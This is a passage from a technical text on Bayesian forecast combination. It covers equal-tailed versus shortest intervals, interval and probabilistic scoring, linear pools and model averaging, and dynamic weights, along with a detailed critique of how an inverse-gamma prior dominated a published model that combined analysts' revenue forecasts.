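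If σ² has an inverse-gamma posterior, the predictive distribution on the log scale has Student-t tails, and the mean of its exponential is infinite. The draws can hide this, since the average of their exponentials is always finite, but that average won't converge as more draws are added because occasional enormous draws raise it. *Hierarchical Dynamic Modeling for Individualized Bayesian Forecasting* (2021), which forecasts shoppers' spending on the log scale, truncates the distribution before computing point forecasts. The median is finite without truncation. A half-normal prior on σ with a scale below 1 in log units also keeps the mean finite, because its tail falls fast enough.

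### Equal-tailed and shortest intervals

The 90% intervals so far have been equal-tailed, with 5% of the probability below and 5% above. The shortest interval instead has the smallest length that contains 90%. For a symmetric distribution with one peak the two are the same. For the log-normal forecast they differ noticeably:

| 90% interval | From | To | Length | Probability below | Probability above |
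|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-tailed | 4.7 | 26.3 | 21.6 | 5% | 5% |
| Shortest | 3.2 | 22.3 | 19.1 | 0.9% | 9.1% |

To find the equal-tailed 90% interval, the forecaster sorts the draws and takes the 5% and 95% points. To find the shortest 90% interval, the forecaster compares every run of consecutive sorted draws that contains 90% of them and keeps the narrowest.

Liu, Gelman and Zheng (2013), in *Simulation-efficient shortest probability intervals*, prefer the shortest interval for skewed distributions, especially when the density is highest at a boundary. For example, if a nonnegative quantity is most likely to be near zero, an equal-tailed interval leaves out the values closest to zero. They suspect that equal-tailed intervals became standard partly because they are easier to compute. The sliding window, which takes the shortest interval containing the required share of the sorted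 draws, is noisy when there are few draws. It also tends to give intervals that are too short, because it picks out places where the draws happen to cluster. Their own method replaces each end point with a weighted average of nearby draws and smooths the weights by resampling. In their tests it was always more accurate than the sliding window, although the equal-tailed interval was more accurate still for a normal distribution.

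There are two good reasons to stay with equal-tailed intervals for forecasts. The first is that an equal-tailed interval stays equal-tailed when the scale changes. Exponentiating the log-scale limits 1.54 and 3.27 gives 4.7 and 26.3, the limits of the equal-tailed interval for the outcome in its original units. The shortest interval on the log scale is also 1.54 to 3.27, but the shortest on the original scale is 3.2 to 22.3.

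The second reason is that, for broad classes of distributions, no scoring rule gives forecasters an incentive to report their true shortest interval, as Brehmer and Gneiting (2020) prove in *Scoring Interval Forecasts*. In one of their examples, distribution F spreads 90% of its probability evenly between 0 and 1, G spreads 90% evenly between 0 and 2, and both spread the rest evenly between 2 and 5. The shortest 90% interval is [0, 1] under F and [0, 2] under G. If a tiny amount of G is mixed into F, [0, 1] holds slightly less than 90%, so the shortest interval jumps to [0, 2]. But the expected scores barely change, so a rule that strictly favoured [0, 1] under F would still favour it under the mixture, even though the correct report is now [0, 2].

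Equal-tailed intervals have a suitable rule, the Winkler interval score. For a 100(1 − α)% interval from a to b, it is

(b − a) + (2/α)·(distance by which the outcome falls outside the interval)

If the outcome in the original example is 2.5, both intervals contain it, and the predictive interval scores 1.73 against 1.64 for the plug-in (lower is better). If the outcome is 3.5, both miss, and the scores are 6.4 and 7.1. The plug-in interval scores slightly better most of the time but worse by a larger margin on the misses. Brehmer and Gneiting show that this score is essentially the only one that meets a few natural requirements, such as treating misses above and below alike and not depending on where zero lies on the scale.

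Counts need more care because the equal-tailed interval may not be unique. In another of their examples, the outcomes 0, 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. Four intervals, from [1, 2] to [0, 3], qualify as the 80% equal-tailed interval. Their coverage ranges from 80% to 100%, but all have the same expected score of 3. A perfect forecaster of small counts can therefore give intervals that contain the outcome more often than their stated level.

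### Pooling densities instead of numbers

In the regression form, uncertainty about the weights widens the forecast. In a linear pool it has no effect on the forecast of a single outcome. With p_k for forecaster k's density, averaging the pool over the posterior of its weights w gives

p(y_{L+1} | D) = ∫ Σ_k w_k p_k(y_{L+1}) p(w | D) dw = Σ_k E(w_k | D) p_k(y_{L+1})

The combined density depends on the weights only through their posterior means, so hierarchical stacking can average its sampled weights. A forecaster who is certain that the first weight is 0.6 issues the same density as one who thinks it equally likely to be 0.2 or 1.0.

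The two forms make different assumptions about how the outcome arises. In a linear pool, the outcome comes from one of the densities, and w_k is the probability that it comes from the k-th. For a single outcome, uncertainty about w_k therefore has no effect beyond its average, just as one toss of a coin equally likely to be biased by the same amount towards heads or tails is still a fair bet. In the regression, the outcome is distributed around the weighted average, so changing a weight moves the centre of the distribution.

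The pool is usually wider despite this. Suppose A's density is normal around 2.0 and B's is normal around 3.0, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, and take 0.597 as the mean weight on A. The pool and the regression with Dirichlet weights both have a mean of 2.40. The pool's variance is 0.25 plus the weighted variance of the two forecast means, 0.24, while the regression divides that second term by α_0 + 1. The pool's 90% interval runs from 1.31 to 3.58, compared with 1.54 to 3.27 for the regression.

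This result assumes that the densities don't depend on the weights, and it holds only for one outcome at a time. If the weight is constant, the probability that the next two outcomes both come from A's density is E(w²). With a posterior standard deviation of 0.164, this is 0.384, whereas treating the posterior mean of 0.597 as exact gives 0.357. Uncertainty about the weight therefore makes long runs of outcomes from the same forecaster's density more likely.

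Many forecasters skip the posterior of w and, much as in stacking, use the weights that gave the pool the best past performance. *Local Prediction Pools* (2021) describes this approach, and *Outcome-dependent density combination by mixture Bayesian predictive synthesis* (2026) uses it as a benchmark. A Bayesian version can still be worthwhile despite the linear-pool result, because the posterior mean can be far from the best-fitting weights when the record is short. After one outcome that A's density predicted much better than B's, the best-fitting weight on A is 1, while the posterior mean under a flat prior is about 2/3.

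### Draws from many models

A linear pool is also the natural way to combine models that each have their own MCMC run. To draw from the pool, the forecaster picks model k with probability w_k and then takes one of that model's predictive draws at random. Equivalently, the forecaster can put all the draws in one list, weight each draw from model k by w_k/S_k, where S_k is the number of draws from that model, and compute weighted quantiles.

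Averaging the draws across models is a mistake. With A's and B's densities from the last example, a weighted average of one independent draw from each has a standard deviation of only 0.36, compared with 0.70 for the pool.

Andersson and Karlsson (2007), in *Bayesian forecast combination for VAR models*, combined 988 models of American GDP growth, using 19 economic series. Each model was a vector autoregression (VAR), which predicts several series together from their past values, and contained GDP and up to three other series. Ordinary Bayesian model averaging works badly for these models because it weights them by marginal likelihood, which measures how well a model predicts all of its series. Adding a variable can change the marginal likelihood a great deal without improving the GDP forecast.

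They replaced the marginal likelihood with a predictive likelihood for GDP alone. For each model, the steps are:

1. Fit the model to the early part of the data.
2. For each later quarter, average the model's density for the GDP outcome over the Gibbs draws of its parameters. Given the parameters this density is normal, so no smoothing of simulated outcomes is necessary.
3. Multiply these averages over the quarters and by the model's prior probability.

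Dividing by the sum over all models gives the weights. The final forecasts then use each model refitted to all the data. Like the log score, the predictive likelihood penalizes overconfidence. If two models have normal predictive distributions with standard deviations of 0.5 and 1, the first has 1.4 times the density of the second when both miss by 0.5, but the second has about 200 times the density of the first when both miss by 2.

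No single model dominated. The best model, which used GDP and jobless claims, had a weight of 0.126, and the top ten together had about half of the total weight. On data from 2000 to 2007, the combination's root mean squared error one quarter ahead was 0.41 percentage points, and a simple autoregression's was 23% higher. At five or more quarters ahead, the autoregression was slightly more accurate. With at most 30 forecasts at each horizon, Andersson and Karlsson did not formally test these differences.

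They also used the MCMC output to put 50% and 68% intervals around the combined forecast for late 2007 to the end of 2009. The central forecast had growth returning slowly to its long-run rate, but a deep recession began in December 2007. Pooling accounts for uncertainty about which of the models to trust, but all 988 were of the same type and fitted to the same period.

### Scoring a forecast held as draws

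The log score and the CRPS are computed from a predictive distribution, but the forecaster has a list of draws. In *Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output*, Krüger, Lerch and colleagues (2019) compared four ways of estimating the distribution from the draws. They call a method consistent if its expected score approaches that of the exact predictive distribution as the number of draws grows.

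| Method | CRPS | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Average the conditional distributions, normal(f^(s), (σ^(s))²) | Consistent if the mean is finite | Consistent under stricter conditions |
| Use the simulated outcomes y^(s) as they are | Consistent if the mean is finite | Not available, since there is no density |
| Smooth the y^(s) into a density | Consistent under strict conditions | Consistent under strict conditions |
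| Fit one normal distribution to the y^(s) | Inconsistent unless the exact distribution is normal | Inconsistent unless the exact distribution is normal |

For the log score in the combination model, the first method gives

−log[ (1/S) Σ_s φ(y; f^(s), σ^(s)) ]

where φ is the normal density. The average has to come before the logarithm. Take two draws with σ = 0.5 and means of 2.0 and 2.8, and an outcome of 3.5. The correct score is 1.87, while averaging the two separate log scores would give 2.97.

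For the CRPS, the simulated outcomes are enough:

(1/S) Σ_s |y^(s) − y| − (1/(2S²)) Σ_s Σ_r |y^(s) − y^(r)|

The first term is the average distance from the draws to the outcome, and the second is half the average distance between draws. With draws of 1.6, 2.3, 2.6 and 3.1 and an outcome of 2.5, these terms are 0.45 and 0.30, so the CRPS is 0.15. For 10,000 draws the double sum has 100 million terms, but an equivalent formula on the sorted draws needs only one pass.

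Krüger and colleagues tested the methods on dependent draws whose exact predictive distribution they knew, a Student-t with 14 degrees of freedom. Averaging the conditional distributions was much more accurate than the other methods. It typically came closer to the exact distribution with 150 draws than smoothing did with 20,000 when measured by the CRPS, and needed only 50 draws to do so when measured by the log score. Smoothing does badly on the log score because the score depends heavily on the tails, where there are few draws.

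The same pattern appeared in forecasts of American GDP growth for 74 quarters, with 16 separate chains run for each forecast. The scores from averaged conditional distributions varied least from chain to chain and tended to be the best. If a forecaster compares two combination methods by smoothing their draws, the difference in scores may therefore be due to the random seeds.

The averaging method requires a formula for the outcome's distribution given the parameters, which the regression model always has. A complicated function of several future outcomes may have no such formula, in which case Krüger and colleagues recommend using the raw draws with the CRPS. They advise against thinning (keeping only every tenth draw or so to reduce the dependence between draws) unless limited storage or computing time requires a small sample and the forecaster averages the conditional distributions.

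## A worked check: combining analysts' revenue forecasts

Analysts at banks and brokerages forecast each company's next quarterly revenue, and the financial press compares the reported figure with the consensus, the plain average of their forecasts. Van Eijk and Ghosh tried to improve on the consensus for 23 large technology companies with a Bayesian combination. They published every prior and several posterior summaries, so we can check how much the data contributed. Because of one number in the prior for σ², the data had almost no effect on the weights or on the discounting of old quarters.

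### The data and the model

The sample consists of the 25 technology companies with the largest market value at the time of the research, minus two with less than nine years of data, leaving 23. The analysts' forecasts come from the Institutional Brokers' Estimate System, a commercial database, and cover the 36 quarters from 2015 to 2023. The sample includes only each analyst's latest forecast for a quarter. Each fit uses L = 12 quarters to forecast the next one, and the window then moves forward one quarter. This gives 24 test quarters per company and 552 forecasts in all.

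For each company and window, the model for the logarithm of revenue is

y_t ~ normal(ω_0 + Σ ω_j x_{t,j}, σ²/p_t(λ)), where p_t(λ) = e^(−λ(L−t)) / Σ_s e^(−λ(L−s))

This is a discounted likelihood. The p_t are positive and sum to one, and a quarter with a small p_t has a large error variance, so it counts for less. With λ = 0, every p_t is 1/12. With λ = 0.25, p_t is 0.23 for the latest quarter and 0.015 for the oldest. The priors are:

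- ω ~ Dirichlet(1, …, 1)
- ω_0 ~ normal(0, 1000)
- λ ~ uniform(0, 1)
- σ² ~ inverse-gamma(0.1, 0.1)

van Eijk and Ghosh call the model fully hierarchical. But the Dirichlet prior has fixed settings and each company has its own fit, so there is no partial pooling of weights across companies.

Analysts sometimes skip a quarter. The model includes only analysts who forecast the test quarter and at least 90% of the quarters in the window, so each can have at most one gap. Instead of spreading a missing analyst's weight over the others, the model fills the gap with a first-order autoregression, or AR(1), for that analyst's log forecasts:

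x_{t+1,j} ~ normal(γ_j + φ_j(x_{t,j} − γ_j), σ_j²)

γ_j is the analyst's usual level, and φ_j is the share of any departure from it that carries over to the next quarter. Each MCMC iteration draws a new value for the missing forecast, so the posterior accounts for uncertainty about it.

The AR(1) uses only the analyst's own forecasts for other quarters, not the other analysts' forecasts for the missing quarter, which are usually a better guide. It also has no seasonal pattern. Its variances σ_j² also have an inverse-gamma(0.1, 0.1) prior. If an analyst's log forecasts differ from the autoregression by about 0.05 per quarter, the prior still keeps σ_j near 0.15, so a filled-in forecast has a standard deviation of more than 10%, even if the other analysts agree to within 2%.

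### Hit rates and win rates

A hit means that the combined forecast and the reported revenue are on the same side of the consensus, so the method correctly predicted a "beat" or a "miss". A win means that the combined forecast was closer to the reported revenue than the consensus was.

van Eijk and Ghosh compared the Bayesian model with two kinds of optimization, each run with five fixed values of λ from 0 to 1. Quadratic programming finds the simplex weights and intercept with the smallest discounted squared error. Nonlinear programming targets the two scores directly. For hits it fits a logistic regression, and for wins it replaces the jump between winning and losing with a smooth curve.

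| Method | Mean hit rate | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian model | 82.4% | 62.7% |
| Quadratic programming, average over λ | 79.7% | 61.2% |
| Nonlinear programming, average over λ | 79.2% | 68.7% |
| Nonlinear programming, λ = 0 | 83.2% | 71.9% |
| Last quarter's revenue | 39.7% | 17.0% |
| Revenue in the same quarter a year earlier | 28.1% | 6.7% |

The Bayesian model has the best hit rate if the optimizers' results are averages over λ, but nonlinear programming with λ = 0 beats it on both scores. The Bayesian model beats quadratic programming on win rate by 8 forecasts out of 552, or about 1.4 percentage points. The standard error of a win rate would be about 2 percentage points even if all 552 forecasts were independent, and technology companies' results in the same quarter are not.

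The paper also cites a 66% hit rate from the forecasting company AKAnomics and a 57.2% win rate from a 2019 study by Fleder and Shah that used credit card transactions. Neither source disclosed which companies it covered, so these comparisons are weak evidence.

### The missing benchmark

Companies beat the revenue consensus more often than they miss it. According to the financial data company FactSet, 65% of S&P 500 companies beat it over a five-year period. In the second quarter of 2021, during the test period, 87% did, including 95% of information technology companies. Predicting a beat every time would therefore give a high hit rate without using any analyst's record.

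van Eijk and Ghosh did not test that rule. The two naive benchmarks they did use are much weaker. For a growing company, revenue a year ago is nearly always below the consensus, so this benchmark predicts a miss almost every time.

In the published results, the Bayesian model and nonlinear programming with λ = 0 have exactly the same hit rate for 17 of the 23 companies, although the first is a regression on revenue and the second a logistic regression on beats. The simplest explanation is that both predicted a beat in nearly every quarter, which would make their hit rate close to the share of quarters in which the company beat the consensus.

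The weights reported for Cisco's last test quarter support this. The logistic regression has an intercept of −7.87 and weights that sum to one, so the log-odds of a beat are the combined log forecast minus 7.87. Cisco's quarterly revenue was around $14 billion, and the natural log of that figure in millions of dollars is about 9.55. If the model uses those units, the log-odds are about 1.7, the probability of a beat is 84%, and the analysts' forecasts would have to fall by about four fifths for the model to predict a miss.

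Win rates need a similar benchmark. A forecast one dollar above the consensus is closer to actual revenue than the consensus is whenever the company beats the consensus by more than 50 cents. Its win rate is therefore almost the same as the share of companies' results that beat the consensus. If that share is around 80%, as the hit rates suggest, this forecast would have a higher win rate than every method in the table.

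The choice of companies probably also raised the share of beats, because the sample consists of the companies that were largest after the test period. Such companies have often exceeded expectations as they grew.

### How the prior fixes the error variance

The calculation below is not in the paper. It uses the published model and priors and one assumption, that errors in log revenue are about 0.02, or 2%. This is of a similar order of magnitude to FactSet's finding that S&P 500 companies' revenues were 1.9% above estimates in aggregate over five years.

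1. Given the other unknowns, σ² has an inverse-gamma distribution with shape 0.1 + 12/2 and rate 0.1 + ½Σ p_t e_t², where e_t is the error in quarter t. Averaging over the intercept, whose prior is almost flat, lowers the shape to 5.6.
2. Because the p_t sum to one, Σ p_t e_t² is an average squared error, not a total. With errors of 2% it is 0.0004, and half of it is 0.0002. The prior contributes 0.1, which is 500 times as much.
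3. The posterior mean of σ² is therefore about 0.1002/4.6 = 0.0218, which makes σ about 0.15. Errors of 5% instead of 2% would change σ by less than 1%.
4. With λ = 0, each past quarter has variance 12σ², so the model treats past errors as having a standard deviation of about 0.51 in logarithms, when the true figure is 0.02. This makes the data's precision about the weights some 650 times too small.

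After averaging over σ² and the intercept, the posterior density of a set of weights is the Dirichlet density times (0.1 + ½S)^(−5.6), where S is the discounted variance of the errors under those weights. Weights that fit perfectly (S = 0) are only about 1% more probable than weights with errors of 2%. The posterior is therefore almost the same as the flat Dirichlet prior, and each of the ten analysts has a mean weight of 0.1.

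The published posterior means of the weights for Cisco's ten analysts lie between 0.095 and 0.104. Their scatter around 0.1 is about what simulation noise would produce if the 40,000 dependent draws were equivalent to some 1,200 independent ones. On the same data, quadratic programming gave all the weight to a single analyst for every λ up to 0.5.

The data determine only the intercept of the combined forecast. Its posterior mean is the discounted average of past errors, so the Bayesian forecast is roughly the plain average of the eligible analysts' forecasts, shifted by how much the company has recently been beating that average. For Cisco the shift is 0.8%. Van Eijk and Ghosh suggest that the model had a good hit rate because it handles uncertainty about λ well, but correcting the plain average for bias would also explain the result.

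### Why every company has the same discount factor

Averaging over σ² and the intercept also gives the posterior of λ. For any given weights it is

p(λ | D) ∝ Π p_t(λ)^(1/2) × (0.1 + ½S(λ))^(−5.6), for λ between 0 and 1

The second factor barely changes with λ, for the same reason as before. The first factor contains no data. It comes from the constants in front of the twelve normal densities, and it is largest when λ = 0, because numbers that sum to one have their largest product when they are all equal. The first factor is proportional to [12 sinh(λ/2)/sinh(6λ)]⁶, and numerical integration gives its mean, median and standard deviation:

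| Posterior of λ | From the formula, without data | Published, range over 23 companies |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.098 | 0.0982 to 0.0986 |
| Median | 0.082 | 0.0819 to 0.0823 |
| Standard deviation | 0.076 | 0.0758 to 0.0762 |

van Eijk and Ghosh took the small values of λ as weak evidence for discounting. But any revenue data with errors of a few percent would have given the same values, so the result is no evidence either way about whether old quarters should count for less. The near-identical posteriors for 23 different companies were a warning sign, since a parameter estimated from each company's own record should vary from company to company.

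### The width of the intervals

The paper does not report how often the prediction intervals contain the outcome, but its formulas determine how wide they are. The next outcome is drawn from a normal distribution with variance σ², and the posterior variance of the intercept is also σ², again because the p_t sum to one. Ignoring the small contribution from the weights, the predictive distribution is a Student-t with about 11 degrees of freedom and a scale of √(2 × 0.1002/5.6) = 0.189.

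The 90% interval therefore extends 0.34 either side of the central forecast on the log scale, or from 29% below it to 40% above it. For a company that analysts expect to report $10 billion in revenue, the interval would run from $7.1 billion to $14.0 billion, whereas a 2% error would be only $200 million.

The forecasting step has a separate problem, because it gives the next quarter a variance of σ², while the fit gives quarter t a variance of σ²/p_t. When λ = 0, the variance in the fit is 12σ² for every quarter, so the next quarter's error has a standard deviation √12, or about 3.5, times smaller than in the fit. When λ = 0.25, its standard deviation is 2.1 times smaller than that of the latest quarter.

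The oversized σ hides this mismatch. With a prior that didn't inflate σ, the interval at λ = 0 would be about 2.5 times too narrow, even though uncertainty about the intercept makes up part of the difference. A stated 90% interval would contain the outcome only about half the time.

The next table shows both problems for errors of 2% and λ = 0. The first column gives the prior rate, which the paper sets to 0.1. The last column uses 12σ² for the next quarter's variance, as in the fit.

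| Prior rate | 90% interval, predicting with σ² | 90% interval, predicting with 12σ² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −29% to +40% | −58% to +137% |
| 0.001 | −3.6% to +3.8% | −9.0% to +9.9% |
| 0.00001 | −1.5% to +1.6% | −3.9% to +4.0% |

If the error variance were known exactly, the right interval would be about ±3.4%. The interval in the middle row of the second column is close to that only because the two mistakes happen to cancel.

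### Repairing the model

The prior for σ² must allow values that suit the data. *On the half-Cauchy prior for a global scale parameter* (2011) points out that the inverse-gamma density falls to zero at zero and so biases a scale upwards, most severely when the true scale is small. It recommends the half-Cauchy distribution, the positive half of a very heavy-tailed bell curve, as the default for the top-level variance of a normal hierarchical model. A half-Cauchy prior with scale 1 on σ is almost flat between 0 and 0.1, so the data would determine σ here.

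Another solution is to divide the log errors by a typical error, such as 0.02, before fitting. The inverse-gamma(0.1, 0.1) prior then adds 0.1 to a rate of about 0.5 from the data, which raises σ² by about a fifth, a tolerable but not negligible amount.

The forecasting step should use the latest quarter's error variance, σ²/p_L(λ). The modeler can also leave out the sum in the definition of p_t, which makes p_t equal to one for the latest quarter and σ² its error variance.

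With these repairs, the data could also change the conclusion about discounting. Suppose the errors in the older six quarters had four times the variance of those in the recent six. Under the published prior, the posterior density at λ = 0.25 is about 0.12 times that at λ = 0. With a negligible prior rate, the factor S(λ)^(−5.5) is about 14 times as large at λ = 0.25 as at λ = 0, and the posterior density is about 1.7 times as large.

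Even with a corrected prior, the weights would be imprecise. If two analysts' forecasts typically differ by 1% and the errors are 2%, twelve quarters of data give the weight a precision of 12 × 0.01²/0.02² = 3, or a standard error of 0.58. The flat prior would still matter a lot, and equal weights would remain a reasonable centre.

A prior sensitivity check would have caught the problem. The simplest is to change the prior's scale by a factor of ten or more and refit the model. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016), for example, uses uniform priors for standard deviations, with an upper limit of 1,000 times a typical standard deviation in the data. Lowering the limit to 100 times left the posterior the same. For the revenue model, lowering the prior rate from 0.1 to 0.001 would have cut σ by a factor of about nine.

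It also helps to compare each posterior with its prior. If they are the same, as they are for the weights here, the data have added no information about that parameter. *An Objective Prior from a Scoring Rule* (2021) compares the posteriors of a between-school variance under two priors. The inverse-gamma prior gave the more concentrated posterior, and the paper cites a 2006 article by Andrew Gelman for the view that this prior is relatively informative.

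### The follow-up with asymmetric errors

In April 2025 van Eijk and Ghosh applied three other error distributions to the same companies and test quarters. The asymmetric Laplace has exponential tails that fall off at different rates. The asymmetric normal joins two half-normal curves of different widths, and the reverse Gumbel has a long tail only on the left. In all three, ω_0 + Σ ω_j x_{t,j} is the mode of the outcome instead of its mean. The parameter τ sets the asymmetry of the first two and has a Beta(2, 2) prior centred on symmetry.

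The follow-up gives the scale a half-Cauchy(0, 1) prior because the software documentation recommends it. It fills in each missing forecast with a draw based on the mean and variance of the other analysts' forecasts for the same quarter, which suits revenue better than the AR(1). However, it leaves out discounting because of the first paper's result for λ, which came from the formula.

| Error distribution | Mean hit rate | Mean win rate |
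|---|---|---|
| Normal (first paper) | 82.4% | 62.7% |
| Asymmetric Laplace | 83.2% | 66.0% |
| Asymmetric normal | 81.7% | 63.0% |
| Reverse Gumbel | 83.9% | 55.8% |

van Eijk and Ghosh suggest that the asymmetric Laplace did better than the normal because its heavy tails coped with the pandemic quarters. That may be right, but the comparison also changes the scale prior, the discounting and the treatment of missing forecasts, so the gain could come from any of them. A comparison with normal errors under the new settings would separate these effects.

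The reverse Gumbel's high hit rate and low win rate are consistent with forecasts that are too high. Its mode lies above its mean, so using the mode as the forecast would predict more beats but overshoot more often.

The hit rates again look like shares of beats. For 16 of the 23 companies, the three new models, the normal model and nonlinear programming with λ = 0 all have the same hit rate.

Later in 2025, van Eijk's master's thesis, *Forecast Combinations Using Asymmetric Loss Functions with Applications in Revenue Forecasting*, combined the two papers. It keeps the first model's priors and both papers' results, so the problems with σ², λ and the forecast variance remain.

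The follow-up also tests the models on 500 simulated datasets of 100 periods each, with four forecasters who each have a true weight of ¼. With asymmetric Laplace errors, the 95% credible intervals for the weights contained the true weight in 99% to 100% of datasets. Van Eijk and Ghosh regard this as slightly higher than expected, but it results from their choice of true weights.

With four forecasters, the flat Dirichlet prior gives each weight a mean of ¼ and a standard deviation of 0.19. Estimated from the data alone, each weight would have a standard error of about 0.20 to 0.23, so the prior and the data influence the posterior about equally. The posterior mean therefore stays close to ¼, varying by about 0.1 from one dataset to the next, while the interval extends about 0.3 on either side.

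The reverse Gumbel simulations show the same effect more strongly. At the two larger error scales, the data gave very little information about the weights, and the intervals contained the true weight in every dataset. When the errors were smaller, as in the asymmetric normal simulations, coverage was between 94% and 97%.

A 95% credible interval has 95% coverage on average over true values drawn from the prior. If coverage is near 100% for true values at the centre of the prior, it is therefore usually below 95% elsewhere. A proper test would use simulation-based calibration, or at least include cases in which one forecaster deserves most of the weight.

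## Weights that change over time and forecasters who come and go

The revenue model in the last section could give old quarters less influence, but it still gave each analyst one fixed weight per window. If one forecaster is better in recessions and another in calm years, the weights should change over time.

### Weights that follow a random walk

The usual model has one equation for the outcome and one for the weights:

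y_t = ω_{0,t} + Σ ω_{j,t} x_{t,j} + ε_t, with ε_t ~ normal(0, σ_t²)

ω_{j,t} = ω_{j,t−1} + u_{j,t}, with u_t ~ normal(0, U_t)

Each period, the weights and the intercept take random steps from their previous values. If U_t is zero, the weights stay constant. With ten forecasters and an intercept, U_t has 66 distinct entries, so most applications set it through a single number, the discount factor δ. *Dynamic Bayesian Predictive Synthesis in Time Series Forecasting* (McAlinn and West, 2016) does this. Before each new outcome, the model divides C_{t−1}, the posterior covariance matrix of the weights, by δ, which amounts to choosing U_t = C_{t−1}(1/δ − 1).

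In the example with forecasters A and B and a known σ of 0.5, the weight w on A had a posterior mean of 0.597 and a variance of 0.0270 after twelve periods. With δ = 0.95, the next period goes as follows:

1. Dividing the variance by 0.95 raises it to 0.0284.
2. If A forecasts 2.0 and B forecasts 3.0, the combined forecast is 2.40, with a variance of 0.25 + 0.0284 = 0.278.
3. If the outcome is 2.0, the forecast was 0.40 too high. The weight moves by 0.0284/0.278 = 0.10 of that error in A's favour, to 0.638, and its variance falls to 0.0255.

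Repeating these steps for every period is called forward filtering. An observation from k periods ago counts δ^k times as much as the latest one, so the record never becomes worth more than 1/(1 − δ) periods. Suppose every period supplies a precision of 1, the prior is flat, and the best weight on A is 0.8 for 100 periods and then drops to 0.2. Twelve periods after the drop, the model has reached:

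| Discount factor | Record is worth (periods) | Posterior standard deviation of w | Average estimate of w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant weights) | 112 | 0.09 | 0.74 |
| 0.99 | 68 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 0.32 | 0.37 |

With a lower discount factor, the weights adapt faster but are noisier when nothing has changed. McAlinn and West recommend values between 0.9 and 0.99. They warn that smaller values may slightly improve short-term forecasts but make long-term ones quite poor.

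Filtering gives the distribution of each period's weights given the data up to that period. MCMC needs a draw of the whole path given all the data, and backward sampling supplies it. The sampler draws the last period's weights from their filtered distribution, then steps back one period at a time. Given the value just drawn for period t + 1, the weights in period t have the distribution

normal( m_t + δ(ω_{t+1} − m_t), (1 − δ)C_t )

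where m_t is the filtered mean. With δ = 0.95, a filtered mean of 0.60, a filtered variance of 0.05 and a next value of 0.70, the draw for period t has mean 0.695 and standard deviation 0.05. Drawing the path in one sweep matters because neighbouring weights are so close that updating one period at a time would be as slow as it is for near-identical forecasters.

The error variance can drift in the same way, with its own discount factor. The estimated variance is then roughly an average of recent squared errors, over about 100 periods for a factor of 0.99 and about 10 for a factor of 0.9.

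### Moving weights on the simplex

Random-walk weights can leave the range from 0 to 1. In 2013, Monica Billio and co-authors proposed a scheme that keeps the weights nonnegative and summing to 1. *Bayesian Forecast Combination with Predictive Priors via Particle Filtering* (Luo, Kang and Luo, 2025) describes and extends it. Each model has a hidden number that follows a random walk, and the exponential formula from hierarchical stacking turns these numbers into weights. The outcome is normal around the weighted average of values drawn from the models' predictive densities. The same step in a hidden number moves a weight much less near 0 or 1 than near one half. With two models, for example, a step of 1 raises a weight of 0.95 only to 0.98. Because the weights are not linear in the hidden numbers, the simple filter no longer applies, and the scheme uses a particle filter instead. Billio and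 co-authors also tried making the hidden numbers depend on past forecast errors. According to Luo and colleagues, this had no significant effect in their applications.

Marco Del Negro and co-authors (2016) instead let the weights of a prediction pool follow an autoregressive process, which pulls them back towards a long-run level. If 90% of any departure from that level carries over to the next period, half of it disappears within seven periods, whereas a random walk has no tendency to return. They also update the parameters of the process along with the weights as new data arrive.

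### Dynamic Bayesian predictive synthesis

Bayesian predictive synthesis (BPS) uses the forecasters' full densities and can correct a bias they all share. A regression on point forecasts ignores how certain each forecaster was, and a linear pool cannot correct a shared bias. McAlinn and West build BPS on earlier work about how a decision maker should learn from experts' opinions.

The decision maker treats the forecasters' densities h_1, …, h_m as data. In principle, Bayes' theorem then requires a joint distribution for the outcome and all the densities, which nobody can write down. The theory needs only two parts of it, the decision maker's prior for the outcome and the expected product of the forecasters' densities. It shows that some Bayesian models consistent with those two parts give

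p(y | h_1, …, h_m) = ∫ α(y | z_1, …, z_m) Π h_j(z_j) dz

Each z_j is a hidden state whose distribution is forecaster j's density. The synthesis function α is the density the decision maker would hold for y if every forecaster had named a single number z_j with complete certainty. To draw from the combined forecast, the decision maker draws one z_j from each forecaster's density and then draws y from α given those values.

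The theory doesn't determine α. If α picks one of the z_j at random with fixed probabilities, the result is a linear pool, with BMA as a special case. McAlinn and West choose a regression with moving weights:

α_t = normal( ω_{0,t} + Σ ω_{j,t} z_{t,j}, σ_t² )

The weights are unrestricted. The random walk and the two discount factors work as before, but the regressors are now hidden states instead of reported numbers. If the weights and σ² are known and forecaster j's density has mean x_j and variance H_j, the combined forecast has mean ω_0 + Σ ω_j x_j and variance σ² + Σ ω_j² H_j. Suppose A's density has mean 2.0, B's has mean 3.0, both have a variance of 0.25, the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, ω_0 is 0, and σ² is 0.25. The combined mean is 2.4 and the variance is 0.38. If both forecasters' variances doubled, the combined variance would rise to 0.51.

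### How the model handles bias and dependence

BPS accounts for dependence between forecasters through the weights, even though the hidden states are independent draws. Suppose the outcome has a prior variance of 1 and each of three forecasters' states equals the outcome plus an error with variance 0.5. The first two forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.9, and the third forecaster's error is independent of both. The regression of the outcome on the states then gives weights of 0.21, 0.21 and 0.39, so the first two forecasters together count for about as much as the third alone.

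The three weights sum to 0.80, and the remaining 0.20 goes to the prior mean through the intercept. If all three forecasters overshoot by 0.5 on average, the intercept falls by 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.40, which removes the bias. In practice the decision maker doesn't have to specify these biases and correlations. The model starts with equal weights and a zero intercept in the prior and updates both from the data.

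### The two sampling blocks

The model has two sets of unknowns, the hidden states and the path of the weights and variances. A Gibbs sampler alternates between them:

1. Given the hidden states for all periods, the model is an ordinary regression with moving weights. Forward filtering and backward sampling draw the whole path of the intercept, weights and variances.
2. Given that path, the states of different periods are independent. The sampler draws each period's states from a density proportional to normal(y_t; ω_{0,t} + Σ ω_{j,t} z_{t,j}, σ_t²) · Π h_{t,j}(z_{t,j}).

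If the forecasters' densities are normal, the second density is normal too. McAlinn and West's forecasters give Student-t densities, which the sampler treats as normal densities with an extra random scale.

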